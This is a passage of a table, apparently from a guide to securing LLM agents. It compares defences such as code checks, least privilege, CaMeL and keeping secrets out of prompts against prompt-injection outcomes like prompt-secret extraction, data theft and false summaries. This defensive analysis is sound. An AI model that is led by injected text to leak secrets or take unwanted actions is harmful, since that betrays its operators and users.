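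| Code checks, least privilege and CaMeL | Can block actions but not forbidden text | Can enforce rules such as the discount cap | Limit theft and unwanted actions but not false summaries |
| No secrets in prompts | No effect | Leaves no secret in the prompt to extract | Protects that secret, but not other data the agent can access |
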